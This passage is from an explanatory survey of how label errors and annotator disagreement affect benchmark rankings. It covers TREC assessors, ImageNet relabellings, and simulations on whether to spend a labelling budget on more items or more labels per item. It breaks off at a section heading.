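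Sometimes assessors' opinions favor particular systems. In TREC's legal track, where teams search for documents relevant to a lawsuit and people do much of the work, correcting the assessors' errors changed the relative scores a great deal. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* explains that the outcome can depend on whether you agree with the people who produced the results or the people who judged them. It also cites simulations by Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in which rankings stayed stable when assessors were conservative about judging documents relevant but were disrupted when assessors were liberal.

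A high correlation across all systems can also hide changes in the order of the best ones. Soboroff and colleagues (2001) picked "relevant" documents at random from the pool, with no human judgments, and the resulting ranking still correlated moderately with the human one. Random picks worked because a document that many systems return is more likely to be in the pool, and good systems tend to return the same documents. But Jung and Lease (2012) note in *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* that the random labels were less reliable for the best systems. If new labels reversed the order of the top six of 33 systems and changed nothing else, only 15 pairs would swap and Kendall's tau would be 0.943, slightly higher than the average Voorhees found.

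### Repeating the test on neural search

Modern collections give assessors less guidance. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe et al., 2025) repeated Voorhees's test on 43 web queries from the 2019 TREC Deep Learning track, which has no written account of what each searcher wanted. Eight information-retrieval academics, two to a query, regraded the documents on a four-point scale without seeing the official grades. They interpreted some queries differently. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know how the speech disorder would develop, while the other imagined a reader with medical knowledge and rejected nearly every document.

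Overlap with the official grades was 0.15, and Fleiss's kappa ranged from 0.17 to 0.28 across the four groups of queries. Much of the disagreement comes from the finer grading scale. When the grades were reduced to relevant and not relevant, overlap was 0.45 to 0.48, about what Voorhees had found. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings averaged 0.897 when the mix of grades included the official ones, and 0.879 when it included only the new annotators' grades. Parry and colleagues give an overlap of 0.36 and a tau of 0.890 for Voorhees's study, so by their figures the rankings were as stable as in that study even though the grades agreed much less.

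Keyword-based systems mostly kept their places in the rankings. The largest swings came from systems that used large language models to order the results or had learned from such models. Runs in which GPT-4o reordered the results of a keyword search lost places significantly, while RankZephyr, a smaller model that had learned from larger ones, often gained some. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on the same queries have fitted some systems to the official assessors' interpretation of those queries.

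As a check, Parry and colleagues turned their annotators' grades into rankings and scored these against the official labels, as they would a search system's. Averaging the annotators' grades gave the best score, 0.81 on a measure of the top ten results that runs from 0 to 1. The leading systems score between 0.78 and 0.80, and the confidence intervals are too wide to separate them from one another or from people. Parry and colleagues propose 0.81 as a reasonable upper bound and warn that a higher score might reflect overfitting. Richie and colleagues' argument applies here too, because a system can also match the official labels better than other people do by being more consistent than they are. Nobody could tell from the official labels alone whether a higher score came from overfitting or from consistency, which limits what another small gain on this collection can show.

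### Rebuilt and replaced image benchmarks

The best-known evidence in machine learning comes from changed test sets. Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set from 10,000 images uploaded to the same website as the originals in a similar period, then scored more than sixty existing models on it without retraining. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking changed little.

| Model | Accuracy on the original set | Accuracy on the new set | Original rank | New rank |
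|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The top two models differed by 0.4 points on the original set and tied, to one decimal place, on the new one. Each new score has a margin of error of about 0.9 points, so the random choice of images could by itself explain the changes in rank among the top models.

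A straight line predicts the new scores well: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points. On average, a model that was ten points ahead on the old images was about eleven ahead on the new ones. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set of 2,000 images, the slope was 1.69. These slopes help rule out a rise in random label errors as an explanation for the drop in accuracy, because it would have narrowed the gaps between models and pushed the slopes below 1.

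Recht and colleagues blame harder images, and offer a simple model of how these could lower every score without changing the order. Give each image a difficulty and each model a skill s, and let the chance of a right answer be Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², a model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

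Raising μ lowers every model's accuracy, but the model with the higher s stays ahead. The same shift of about a third of a unit inside the brackets lowers 82.9% to 73% and AlexNet's 56.5% to 43%, both within about a point of the measured scores. Recht and colleagues say this should not be taken as the true explanation. This explanation also assumes that the same images are hard for every model, which is when rankings are least likely to change.

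The new images were harder partly because too few people had judged each one. Recht and colleagues had matched them to the old set on the share of workers who selected each image, but they estimated that share from as few as ten workers. An image that half of all workers would select has a 17% chance of getting at least seven votes out of ten. The pool of candidates contained many such images, so some got in by chance, whereas the original ImageNet images had already passed one filter. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed each image to 40 workers, who selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After correcting for the bias, they could explain all but 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy. The small number of votes per candidate image therefore accounted for about eight points of the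 fall, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

ImageNet and its rebuilt version share the same classes, image source and careful human filtering. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) dropped all three in *ImageNot*. They chose 1,000 categories that do not occur in ImageNet and took 1,000 images for each from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images. A language model compared each caption with the category's dictionary definition, and the best matches became the dataset. No person checked any label. They then trained nine well-known architectures from scratch, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt. They gave every architecture the same tuning budget, fixed in advance, to avoid steering the results towards the known order.

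The nine architectures ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracies were lower on ImageNot, at about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85%, but relative improvements were nearly the same. The best architecture scored about one and a half times as high as AlexNet on both datasets. When each architecture's accuracy is divided by AlexNet's, the scores on the two datasets fall along a line with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that "clean labels may not be necessary to measure progress effectively", and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems credits this result with inspiring the proof about single labels.

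This result is strong evidence that the field would have preferred the same architectures if it had developed around a messier benchmark, but weaker evidence about how noisy test labels affect rankings. The training labels came from the same captions as the test labels, so if captions regularly mislabel one category as another, a model can learn the mistake and score higher on the test. The images and categories also changed, and nobody measured how many labels are wrong, so low accuracy could come from wrong labels or from the greater variety of the pictures. The nine architectures were also chosen because each marked a notable shift in design, and they span 28 points on ImageNet. Adjacent models on a current leaderboard are much closer. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained the same architectures on CIFAR-10 three times each, most of the best ones had overlapping margins of error.

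Model rankings have been less consistent across other changes of dataset. Kornblith and colleagues (2019), whom Salaudeen and Hardt cite as the closest earlier work, found that rankings did not replicate cleanly on some smaller and older image collections, though accuracy on ImageNet still correlated strongly with accuracy on those collections.

In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) compared methods for finding wrong labels, not image classifiers. They paid 933 medically screened crowd workers for 496,377 yes/no judgments on about 16,600 photographs of skin conditions, merged the votes with a statistical model that estimates each worker's expertise, and had specialists review a sample. They counted 32% of the diagnoses as wrong. A method called SelfClean was best at finding these errors, and also at finding those in CIFAR-10N, a relabelled set of everyday images with 9%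 errors. This agreement is reassuring, but it is weak evidence that rankings are stable, because the methods differed little on the skin images. There, SelfClean gave a wrong label a higher suspicion score than a right one only 58% of the time, and two rival methods did no better than chance.

### Close contests at the top

The evidence is less reassuring for the best models, which leaderboards exist largely to rank. When Beyer and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation images, the original scores closely predicted the new ones for the weaker half of their models, with a slope of 0.86, but predicted them less closely for the stronger models.

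*Hard or Mislabeled?* (November 2026) ran a larger test by correcting labels in ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that earlier models had got wrong. Choosing images this way also selects for bad labels, because a model that correctly names a mislabelled image is counted as wrong. After correction, the score of the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Half of its original errors had been on images for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer. The ranking changed much less than the scores. Kendall's tau between the original and corrected rankings was 0.90. Under stricter scoring of the images drawn from ImageNet, it was 0.93, and the top ten models moved by at most two places. The correction missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found, so the real change may be larger.

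The correction did reverse a conclusion about one group of models, however. Before it, 22 models trained on captioned images scored 3.7 points worse on ImageNet-Hard than their performance on ordinary images would predict, and afterwards they scored 2.1 points better than predicted. Someone using the uncorrected benchmark to decide which kind of training makes models robust would have reached the wrong conclusion, even though the ranking of models barely changed.

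Language-model rankings look more stable in simulations of label noise than after relabelling. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests the safety and cultural sensitivity of language models across countries, randomly flipped its judge's labels in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on observed disagreement. The rankings stayed close to the original, with an average Spearman correlation (another measure on which 1 means the same order) between 0.933 and 0.975. But random flips are the mildest kind of error, and the paper says that the simulations do not rule out systematic bias. In the 2012 work on TREC assessors, for example, disagreement depended on how highly the systems had ranked a document, and simulations that included this link produced less stable rankings than simulations that flipped judgments at a flat rate.

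Correcting real labels can change rankings more. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) re-ran 16 agents that turn questions into database queries on a corrected part of BIRD, a popular test of this skill. On average, 16.4 of an agent's answers changed from wrong to right, and 8.0 changed from right to wrong. Twelve of the 16 agents scored higher, and the ranking changed significantly. In *RePOPE* (2025), a relabelled test of whether models report objects that aren't in a picture, some of the highest-scoring models fell to the bottom of the ranking.

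*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that the leading systems for choosing a word's meaning in a sentence score within a point of one another, while a few percent of the gold labels are wrong. It argues that these errors "start deciding the order". Many mature benchmarks are now in the same situation. More single-labelled items would help if the errors are random, but not if one of the leading systems shares the annotators' mistakes. Measuring how stable the whole ranking is cannot show which case applies.

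## When label errors favour one model over another

A model that makes the same mistakes as the annotators is marked correct for them, so a weaker model may score higher than a better one. Dorner and Hardt's argument for single labels rules out this case by assuming that labels are at least as accurate on items where only the better model is right as on items where only the worse one is.

### A reversed ranking

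Take two models with accuracies of 80% and 85% on yes/no items, whose errors are independent of each other. Only the better model is right on 17% of the items (0.85 × 0.20), and only the worse model is right on 12% (0.80 × 0.15). Suppose the annotators label correctly 70% of the time where only the better model is right, and 90% of the time where only the worse model is right. By the formula given earlier, the expected gap between the measured accuracies is

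(2 × 0.7 − 1) × 0.17 − (2 × 0.9 − 1) × 0.12 = 0.4 × 0.17 − 0.8 × 0.12 = −0.028

On average, the better model scores 2.8 points lower than the worse one. The following table shows the effect of majority voting, calculated with the same normal approximation as before.

| Labels per item | Label accuracy where only the better model is right | Label accuracy where only the worse model is right | Expected lead of the better model (points) | Chance that it wins with 900 labels | Chance that it wins with 9,000 labels |
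|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 90.0% | −2.8 | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 97.2% | −1.7 | 30% | 4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 99.1% | −0.3 | 47% | 39% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 99.7% | +0.8 | 57% | 70% |

With single labels, a budget ten times larger makes it almost certain that the worse model will score higher. Voting helps because it raises a label accuracy of 70% much more than one of 90%, which has little room to improve. The worse model still leads with five votes per item, but seven votes put the models in the right order. However, 900 labels cover only 128 items at seven votes each, so the better model then wins only slightly more than half the time.

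A fairly small difference in label accuracy can reverse the order of two models. If labels are 90% accurate where only the worse model is right, the order reverses once they are less than about 78% accurate where only the better model is right. For models with accuracies of 84% and 85%, that threshold rises to about 87%, a difference of three points, so the order is easiest to reverse when the models are close in accuracy.

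The table also assumes that annotators have the same 70% chance of being right on every item that only the better model gets right. If they are instead always right on 70% of those items and always wrong on the other 30%, a single label still leaves the better model 2.8 points behind. Extra votes can't correct mistakes that all annotators share, but they remove occasional errors on items that only the worse model gets right, and those errors had favoured the better model. With five votes per item, its deficit grows to 5.0 points.

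Voting also does harm when most annotators make the same mistake on each of these items. If label accuracy is 40% where only the better model is right, and the rest of the example is unchanged, the better model trails by 13.0 points with one label per item, 16.4 with three and 18.0 with five. Dorner and Hardt's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it defines the majority's answer as correct.

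### A question that invites a yes

ImageNet's labels contain systematic errors despite many votes, because its workers judged one proposed label at a time. A worker shown a stocky terrier and asked whether it is an American Staffordshire terrier may well say yes, without knowing that "Staffordshire bull terrier" is another ImageNet category.

Tsipras and colleagues measured the effect on 10,000 validation images, ten from each category. They combined each image's original label with the top five predictions of ten models, which gave about 14 possible labels per image. They then asked workers about each label separately, as ImageNet's builders had done. For nearly 40% of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's own. They often accepted as many as ten labels for an image in which they saw only one object. When new workers had to choose from the most likely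 labels shown side by side, they chose far fewer.

Many of the workers' mistakes therefore came from the question they were asked, and more workers answering the same question would have repeated them. Votes did little to separate lookalike categories, so the accuracy of those labels depended mostly on the search engines that had found the images. Workers accepted both "kuvasz" and "Great Pyrenees", two breeds of large white dog, for pictures of either, yet a strong model could often tell such pairs apart, probably because the search results had kept them mostly separate. For other pairs, such as "laptop" and "notebook", no model did much better than chance. Workers had received the same Wikipedia link for both of those categories.

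When an image contains several objects, models can also learn which one ImageNet tends to label. More than a fifth of the 10,000 images contained objects from at least two ImageNet categories, and in 650 of them most workers chose a main object other than the one ImageNet names. Models still gave ImageNet's label for these images much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, people who see a soldier in a pickelhaube, the spiked Prussian helmet, tend to name the military uniform, while ImageNet's label is "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that models learn that uniforms often appear in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", while pickelhauben seldom appear in pictures labelled "military uniform". ImageNet's builders used the same procedure for the training and test sets, so a model can learn their labelling habits from the training set and score higher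 on the test set by repeating them.

### Wrong labels in ten test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) made the best-known measurement of wrong test labels in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Relabelling every item would have been too expensive, so they used a method called confident learning to choose which items people should check.

The method starts with a model that gives each item a probability for every class, without having trained on that item's label. The threshold for each class is the average probability the model gives that class over the items labelled with it. If an image labelled "tiger" has a probability for "cheetah" above the cheetah threshold, it counts as a likely cheetah. The method counts such cases for every pair of classes and adjusts for the size of each class to estimate the share of labels that are wrong. The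 researchers then flagged the corresponding number of items, starting with those where the model's probability for another class most exceeded its probability for the given label.

Five Mechanical Turk workers checked each flagged item, except in the two largest sets, where they checked a random sample of the flagged items. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors.

| Test set | Items in the set | Flagged items checked | Confirmed as errors | Estimated share of wrong labels |
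|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7,532 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 20,371 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon | 9,996,437 | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
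| QuickDraw | 50,426,266 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

The average label error rate is 3.3%. Northcutt and colleagues call this a lower bound because nobody checked the items the algorithm had passed over, but their definition of an error pushes the figure up, since it includes cases where the workers couldn't agree on any answer. Of ImageNet's 2,916 errors, 598 were disagreements of this kind. On another 597 images a majority thought that both labels fitted, and on 293 a majority thought that neither did. Only 1,428 images, under 3% of the validation set, had a replacement label that most workers accepted.

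For IMDB's film reviews, 552 of the 725 errors were splits. The original labels came from the reviewers' own star ratings, which seem better evidence of what a reviewer thought than the divided opinions of five annotators. IMDB's 2.9% error rate is therefore due more to reviews that are hard to interpret than to wrong labels.

To find out what the algorithm had missed, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, including one flagged and one unflagged image from each category where possible. They spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with five for the workers. They found a problem with 16% of the unflagged images, which led Northcutt and colleagues to estimate that closer to 20% of ImageNet's validation labels are in error. But in more than half of those cases, the given label was right and a second label also fitted. If only wrong labels are counted, the experts' results imply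 that about 9% of the validation set is mislabelled.

Workers and experts found errors in nearly the same share of the flagged images, 42% and 41%. But workers accepted the algorithm's replacement label for 25% of the images and experts for only 18%, because experts more often saw that neither label was right. For example, one image labelled "tick" shows a camel spider, and workers chose the proposed correction, "scorpion". A camel spider is neither, but workers saw only those two names and "scorpion" looked plausible. The same kind of leading question had caused errors in the original labels.

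### Larger models repeat more of the wrong labels

Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image models on ImageNet before and after removing the images that had no agreed label and correcting the 1,428 that had one. The models' ranking barely changed, as it had on Recht and colleagues' rebuilt test set.

On the 1,428 corrected images alone, however, models that matched the original wrong labels most often tended to match the corrected labels least often.

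| Model | Matches the original, wrong label | Matches the corrected label | Rank by original labels | Rank by corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet (large) | 19.6% | 66.3% | 1 | 29 |
| Xception | 17.6% | 68.3% | 2 | 24 |
| ResNet-152 | 15.3% | 70.4% | 5 | 16 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.5% | 73.7% | 20 | 2 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% | 34 | 1 |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% | 31 | 34 |

NASNet, a large model, reproduced the wrong label three times as often as the small ResNet-18. These errors are therefore not random, because a large model could predict random errors no better than a small one. AlexNet, an old and weak model, did badly on both measures, so being weak does not by itself protect a model.

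The effect on the whole benchmark is small because few images are involved. On the 1,428 images, NASNet is 13 points ahead of ResNet-18 under the original labels and 16 points behind under the corrected ones, a swing of 29 points. These images make up 2.9% of those with an agreed label, so the wrong labels add about 0.9 points to NASNet's lead over ResNet-18 in overall accuracy. NASNet's true lead is more than ten points, so the errors don't change the order of these two models. But a 0.9-point advantage could change the order of models that score within a point of each other.

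Northcutt and colleagues calculated how models would compare on noisier test data by randomly removing correctly labelled images, which raises the share of mislabelled ones. In their calculation, ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 in corrected accuracy when about 9% of the images are mislabelled, compared with 2.9% in the actual test set. Someone who had only the original labels would still choose ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 overtakes the larger VGG-19 when the share of mislabelled images rises by five percentage points, but that result is based on only 18 mislabelled images.

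The 9% is hard to reconcile with the accuracies in the table. ResNet-18 is 8.7 points ahead on the mislabelled images, so for the two models to be equally accurate at 9%, ResNet-50 would have to be less than one point ahead on all the others. The standard versions of these models differ by about six points on the whole validation set, which would make them equally accurate at about 40%. Northcutt and colleagues also tested a second copy of ResNet-50, from another software library, that did worse on the corrected labels, and the 9% may refer to that copy. Their result shows that patterned errors can reverse a ranking, but 9% shouldn't be used as a general threshold.

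The link with model size is also uncertain. The two copies of ResNet-50 have the same design but matched the corrected labels on 73.7% and 66.8% of the images, so size can't explain everything. The selection of images to check and the proposed replacement labels also came from a ResNet-50, and this may have favoured similar models. Northcutt and colleagues leave the cause open. Large models may learn the errors in the training labels more thoroughly, or researchers may have picked designs over the years for scoring well on these validation labels.

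### Smaller gains under better labels

If models score well partly by predicting the habits of ImageNet's builders, improvements should shrink when other people supply the labels. Beyer and colleagues tested this by relabelling the validation set using a different question. They collected candidate labels from six varied models and kept the original label for the roughly half of images where all the models agreed with it. For the rest, five raters saw up to eight candidates side by side and answered yes, no or maybe to each.

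Beyer and colleagues merged the answers with a statistical method that estimates each rater's error rates and gives less weight to unreliable raters. This worked better than a simple majority vote when they compared the results with experts' labels on 256 images. The new labels, called ReaL, allow several correct answers per image and cover 46,837 images. The process left the other 3,163 images without a label.

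Among the stronger half of the models, each point gained on the original labels corresponded to only 0.51 points on the new ones, compared with 0.86 among the weaker half. Noisy Student, then one of the best models, beat BiT-L by 0.83 points on the original labels (88.38% to 87.55%) but by only 0.01 on the new ones (90.55% to 90.54%). BiT-L was one of the six models that proposed labels, which may have helped it slightly on the new labels. Both models matched the new labels more often than the original ImageNet labels did (90.02%).

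A second test gives more direct evidence that models had learned the labelling habits. For images that fit several labels, Beyer and colleagues calculated how often a random choice among the correct labels would match ImageNet's. Desktop computers usually appear with a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a random choice would match on only 29.9% of the images in that category. Noisy Student matched on 71.1%. A model that correctly identifies the objects in a picture can beat random choice only by also predicting which one ImageNet's builders had searched for.

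*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports a complete reannotation of the validation images and shows which models benefit from the old labels. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every object that a person would notice immediately. They studied groups of related categories together, rewrote unclear definitions and discussed difficult cases with the researchers. The study found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the images fit several labels, and 3.8% of the images show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

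Volkov and colleagues tested supervised models (trained on ImageNet's own labels), models trained on captioned images, and multimodal language models, which process both text and images. The last column of the table covers 2,763 images for which the annotators found exactly one correct label, different from the original.

| Model | How it learned to name images | Accuracy on the original labels | Accuracy on the new labels | Accuracy where the original label was wrong |
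|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | ImageNet's labels | 91.3% | 91.4% | 35.6% |
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet's labels | 87.1% | 88.2% | 36.7% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | Captioned images | 86.7% | 89.0% | 42.6% |
| SigLIP | Captioned images | 84.9% | 87.9% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | 46.1% |

EfficientNetV2 was slightly ahead of the giant version of SigLIP 2 on the original labels but is 0.8 points behind on the new labels. EVA-02 is still the best model overall, but its lead over GPT-5.4 shrank from 18.8 points to 13.7. On the images whose original label was wrong, the order of the five models is exactly reversed.

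Some of the gain on the new labels comes from scoring that accepts any correct label. That can't explain the last column, where each image has only one correct label. But the annotators saw suggestions from a model trained on captioned images, and Volkov and colleagues concede that these suggestions may have influenced them. This could have helped the SigLIP models in particular.

An earlier relabelling of 625 categories found the same pattern. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report that the new labels raised scores by 6 to 11 points for multimodal language models, 3 to 4 for most models trained on captions, and at most 1.3 for models trained on ImageNet's labels. Their trained annotators also looked again at difficult images on which GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024, disagreed with the new labels. Without knowing which label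 came from the model, the annotators adopted its answer or added it to theirs about half the time, so they had missed many correct labels on these images.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that ReaL and the 2026 reannotation agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the validation images, so no set of new labels settles which labels are correct. Both sets nonetheless indicate that the older labels favour the models that learned from them.

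### Errors that builders select

Keeping only the items that current models get wrong, as ImageNet-Hard's builders did, can also concentrate systematic label errors in a benchmark. *Hard or Mislabeled?* reports that 66 models trained on ImageNet's labels all failed on the same 1,892 validation images. Of those images that the new annotation could decide, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set.

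Only 11% of the images were what a benchmark builder would want, a correctly labelled picture of a single object that no model could name. In 71%, at least one model had named something that was in the picture. Each time stricter selection halved the number of remaining images, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. More votes on the proposed label would help little if the workers had already accepted it once.

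A human check after the selection can prevent this. For the test set ImageNet-A, people looked through photographs that an earlier model got wrong and picked out clear pictures of single objects. About 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet itself.

Wrong labels can also favour models with a general habit, such as saying yes too easily. *RePOPE* corrected the labels in a test of whether models report objects that aren't in a picture. On one part of the test, the number of objects wrongly reported almost doubled for most models, because the old labels had counted about half of those false claims as correct. This bias comes from an imbalance in the labels and does not depend on shared training data.

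### Which errors more votes can remove

The errors that repeated labelling can fix are independent slips, which also do the least harm when single labels are used to rank models. Voting among annotators is therefore most useful when they are right more often than not on every item but slip more often on items the better model gets right, as in the first example above.

When label errors come from the question annotators are asked, the question has to change. Showing the candidate labels side by side removed much of the confusion in Tsipras and colleagues' experiment. However, annotators can't pick a correct label that isn't among the candidates, and both Tsipras and Beyer took most of their candidates from models. Volkov and colleagues also had to change their instructions. At first they asked for every object in an image, but the labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked for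 objects a few dozen pixels wide. More annotators would have produced longer lists of tiny objects, so the researchers asked only for what people notice immediately.

When two categories mean the same thing, as "laptop" and "notebook" do, voting is pointless and the scoring rule has to change. Volkov and colleagues accept either name. For images with several objects, they accept any correct label or crop the image to show only one object.

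If annotators don't know enough, the builder needs better annotators or another source of information. Beyer and colleagues found that ordinary raters often could not judge animal categories, so they counted ImageNet's original label as a sixth vote on those images, because the search results behind it drew indirectly on expert websites. Volkov and colleagues cite earlier work in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd labels on finely divided categories. ImageNet labels one of their example images "Saharan horned viper", but the snake is a sidewinder, which looks nearly identical to most people. They established this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and more crowd labels for the same picture would not have revealed it.

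More labels from the same people can't reveal a mistake they share, but a small sample labelled in a better way can. To compare two existing models, experts need to check only the items on which the models disagree. They can then compare how often the benchmark's labels are right on the items that each model gets right. In the opening example, 100 items of each kind would give about 70% and 90%, with margins of error of roughly nine and six points, enough to see the problem. At the pace of Northcutt's experts, two reviewers would need under eight hours in total for the 200 items. The check doesn't carry over to future models, but it can show whether a current leader is ahead because of label errors.

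## Spending a fixed labelling budget on more items or more labels

Taking a vote among several annotators removes their independent mistakes, but every extra label uses money that could have bought another item. Dorner and Hardt proved that, for yes/no items and a large enough budget, one label per item is the best way to tell which of two models is more accurate. Korn and Welty (2026) wrote in *Building better AI benchmarks*, on Google Research's blog, that builders often need more than ten labels per item. Both recommendations assume a fixed budget B = N × K, for N items with K labels each. They differ mostly because Dorner and Hardt wanted to compare models on the majority's answer, while Korn and Welty mainly wanted to compare them on the whole spread of human answers.

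### A simulated contest between two models

The advice to use more than ten labels comes from a simulation in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), which started from five datasets with several labels per item. In Toxicity, people judged social media comments, and in D3code, raters from 21 countries judged whether texts were offensive. DICES is the set of chatbot conversations described earlier, and JobsQ1 and JobsQ3 contain answers to two questions about job-related tweets. The simulation fitted each dataset with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates sets of shares that add up to 100%. Each draw represents one item and gives the share of people who would choose each answer. For example, 90% of people might label one comment "toxic" and 55% the next.

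For each item, the simulator draws K human answers from these shares. Model A also draws K answers from them, so it imitates the crowd perfectly. Model B draws its answers from a mixture, which in the main results is 70% the crowd's shares and 30% a random set of shares that changes from item to item. B is worse than A by construction, and a good test should detect this.

Pandita and colleagues scored both models against the human answers and recorded model A's lead. They then repeated the simulation with the two models' answers shuffled together to see how large a lead can arise by chance. The p-value is the share of these chance leads that exceed the real ones, and a result counts as significant if its p-value is 0.05 or lower. They tried total budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and from 1 to 500 labels per item, with 1,000 runs for each setting, to find the smallest budget that gave a significant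 result.

The main figures for single labels can be checked by hand. Under the distribution fitted to Toxicity, two people agree on about 63.5% of comments, and model A matches a single human label at the same rate. Model B matches the label on 0.7 × 63.5% + 0.3 × 50%, or 59.5%, so model A leads by 4 points. With 2,500 comments, the normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.012. Both the lead and the p-value match the simulation. A p-value of 0.05 under this method means that the better model scores higher about 99% of the time, which is stricter than the 95% in the earlier example of 900 labels.

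By the same arithmetic, about 1,300 single labels would be enough. The simulation reports 2,500 because the next smaller budget it tried was 1,000. The budgets it reports are therefore upper limits on the number of labels needed, and some differences between them may be smaller than they look.

### Accuracy needs few labels per item

For each of two scoring rules, the table shows the setting with the smallest budget that gave a significant result in the August 2025 version of *Forest vs Tree*. Accuracy compares the model's most common answer with the most common human answer. Total variation compares the model's whole distribution of answers with the human one. Pandita and colleagues leave out the usual factor of one half from total variation, which doubles every distance but does not affect any comparison. The number of items is the budget divided by the labels per item.

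| Dataset | Possible answers | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: labels per item | Accuracy: items | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: labels per item | Total variation: items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2 | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| D3code | 2 | 2,500 | 2 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| DICES | 3 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| JobsQ1 | 5 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
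| JobsQ3 | 12 | 500 | 100 | 5 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

On accuracy, the simulation agrees with Dorner and Hardt. For items with two possible answers, which their theorem covers, the cheapest designs used one label per item on Toxicity and two on D3code. The reported p-value for two labels on D3code is 0.037, and the hand calculation gives about 0.040 for single labels with the same budget. After 1,000 runs, that difference is too small to make D3code a real exception.

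Pandita and colleagues also show how often model A beats model B on the Toxicity distribution when they divide 2,500 labels in different ways and add less noise to B than to A.

| Labels per item | Items | A wins on accuracy | A wins on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

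The accuracy column falls steeply, partly because ties count as failures and become common when there are only ten items. But ties account for little of the drop from 86% to 70% between one label per item and five, and five is a normal choice for a benchmark.

A simulation by Pandita and colleagues gives some support to voting when there are more than two possible answers, a case Dorner and Hardt left open. The simulation used artificial datasets in which one answer was more common than the others, and kept the total budget at 1,000 labels. For accuracy, the best number of labels per item was 1 with two possible answers, 2 with three, 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with twelve.

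The 12-category tweet question, with 100 labels on each of five tweets, is only weak evidence for this. The fitted distribution makes the tweets practically identical. On each, about 27% of people choose the same favourite category and about 14% choose the runner-up, so a model could get a perfect score by naming that favourite every time, whatever the tweet. The fit is also poor. Its average error on a category's share is 8.7 percentage points, which is larger than the average share itself (8.3%).

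The simulator also combines each model's answers by vote, and this affects the result here more than the human labels do. When K is 1, model A gives one random answer from the crowd's distribution. On the 12-category question, it matches a single human label only 15% of the time, against 13% for B, and telling them apart would take roughly 3,200 labels. A real classifier normally gives its most likely answer. If A and B did that, A would always give the crowd's most common label and B would miss it on about 70% of the tweets. By a rough calculation, about 70 single labels would then be enough, compared with the 500 in the table. Most of the benefit of 100 votes in this case comes from reducing randomness in the models' answers, which cost almost nothing to collect, so a benchmark builder would gain little by paying for 100 human votes.

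### Why distances between distributions need many

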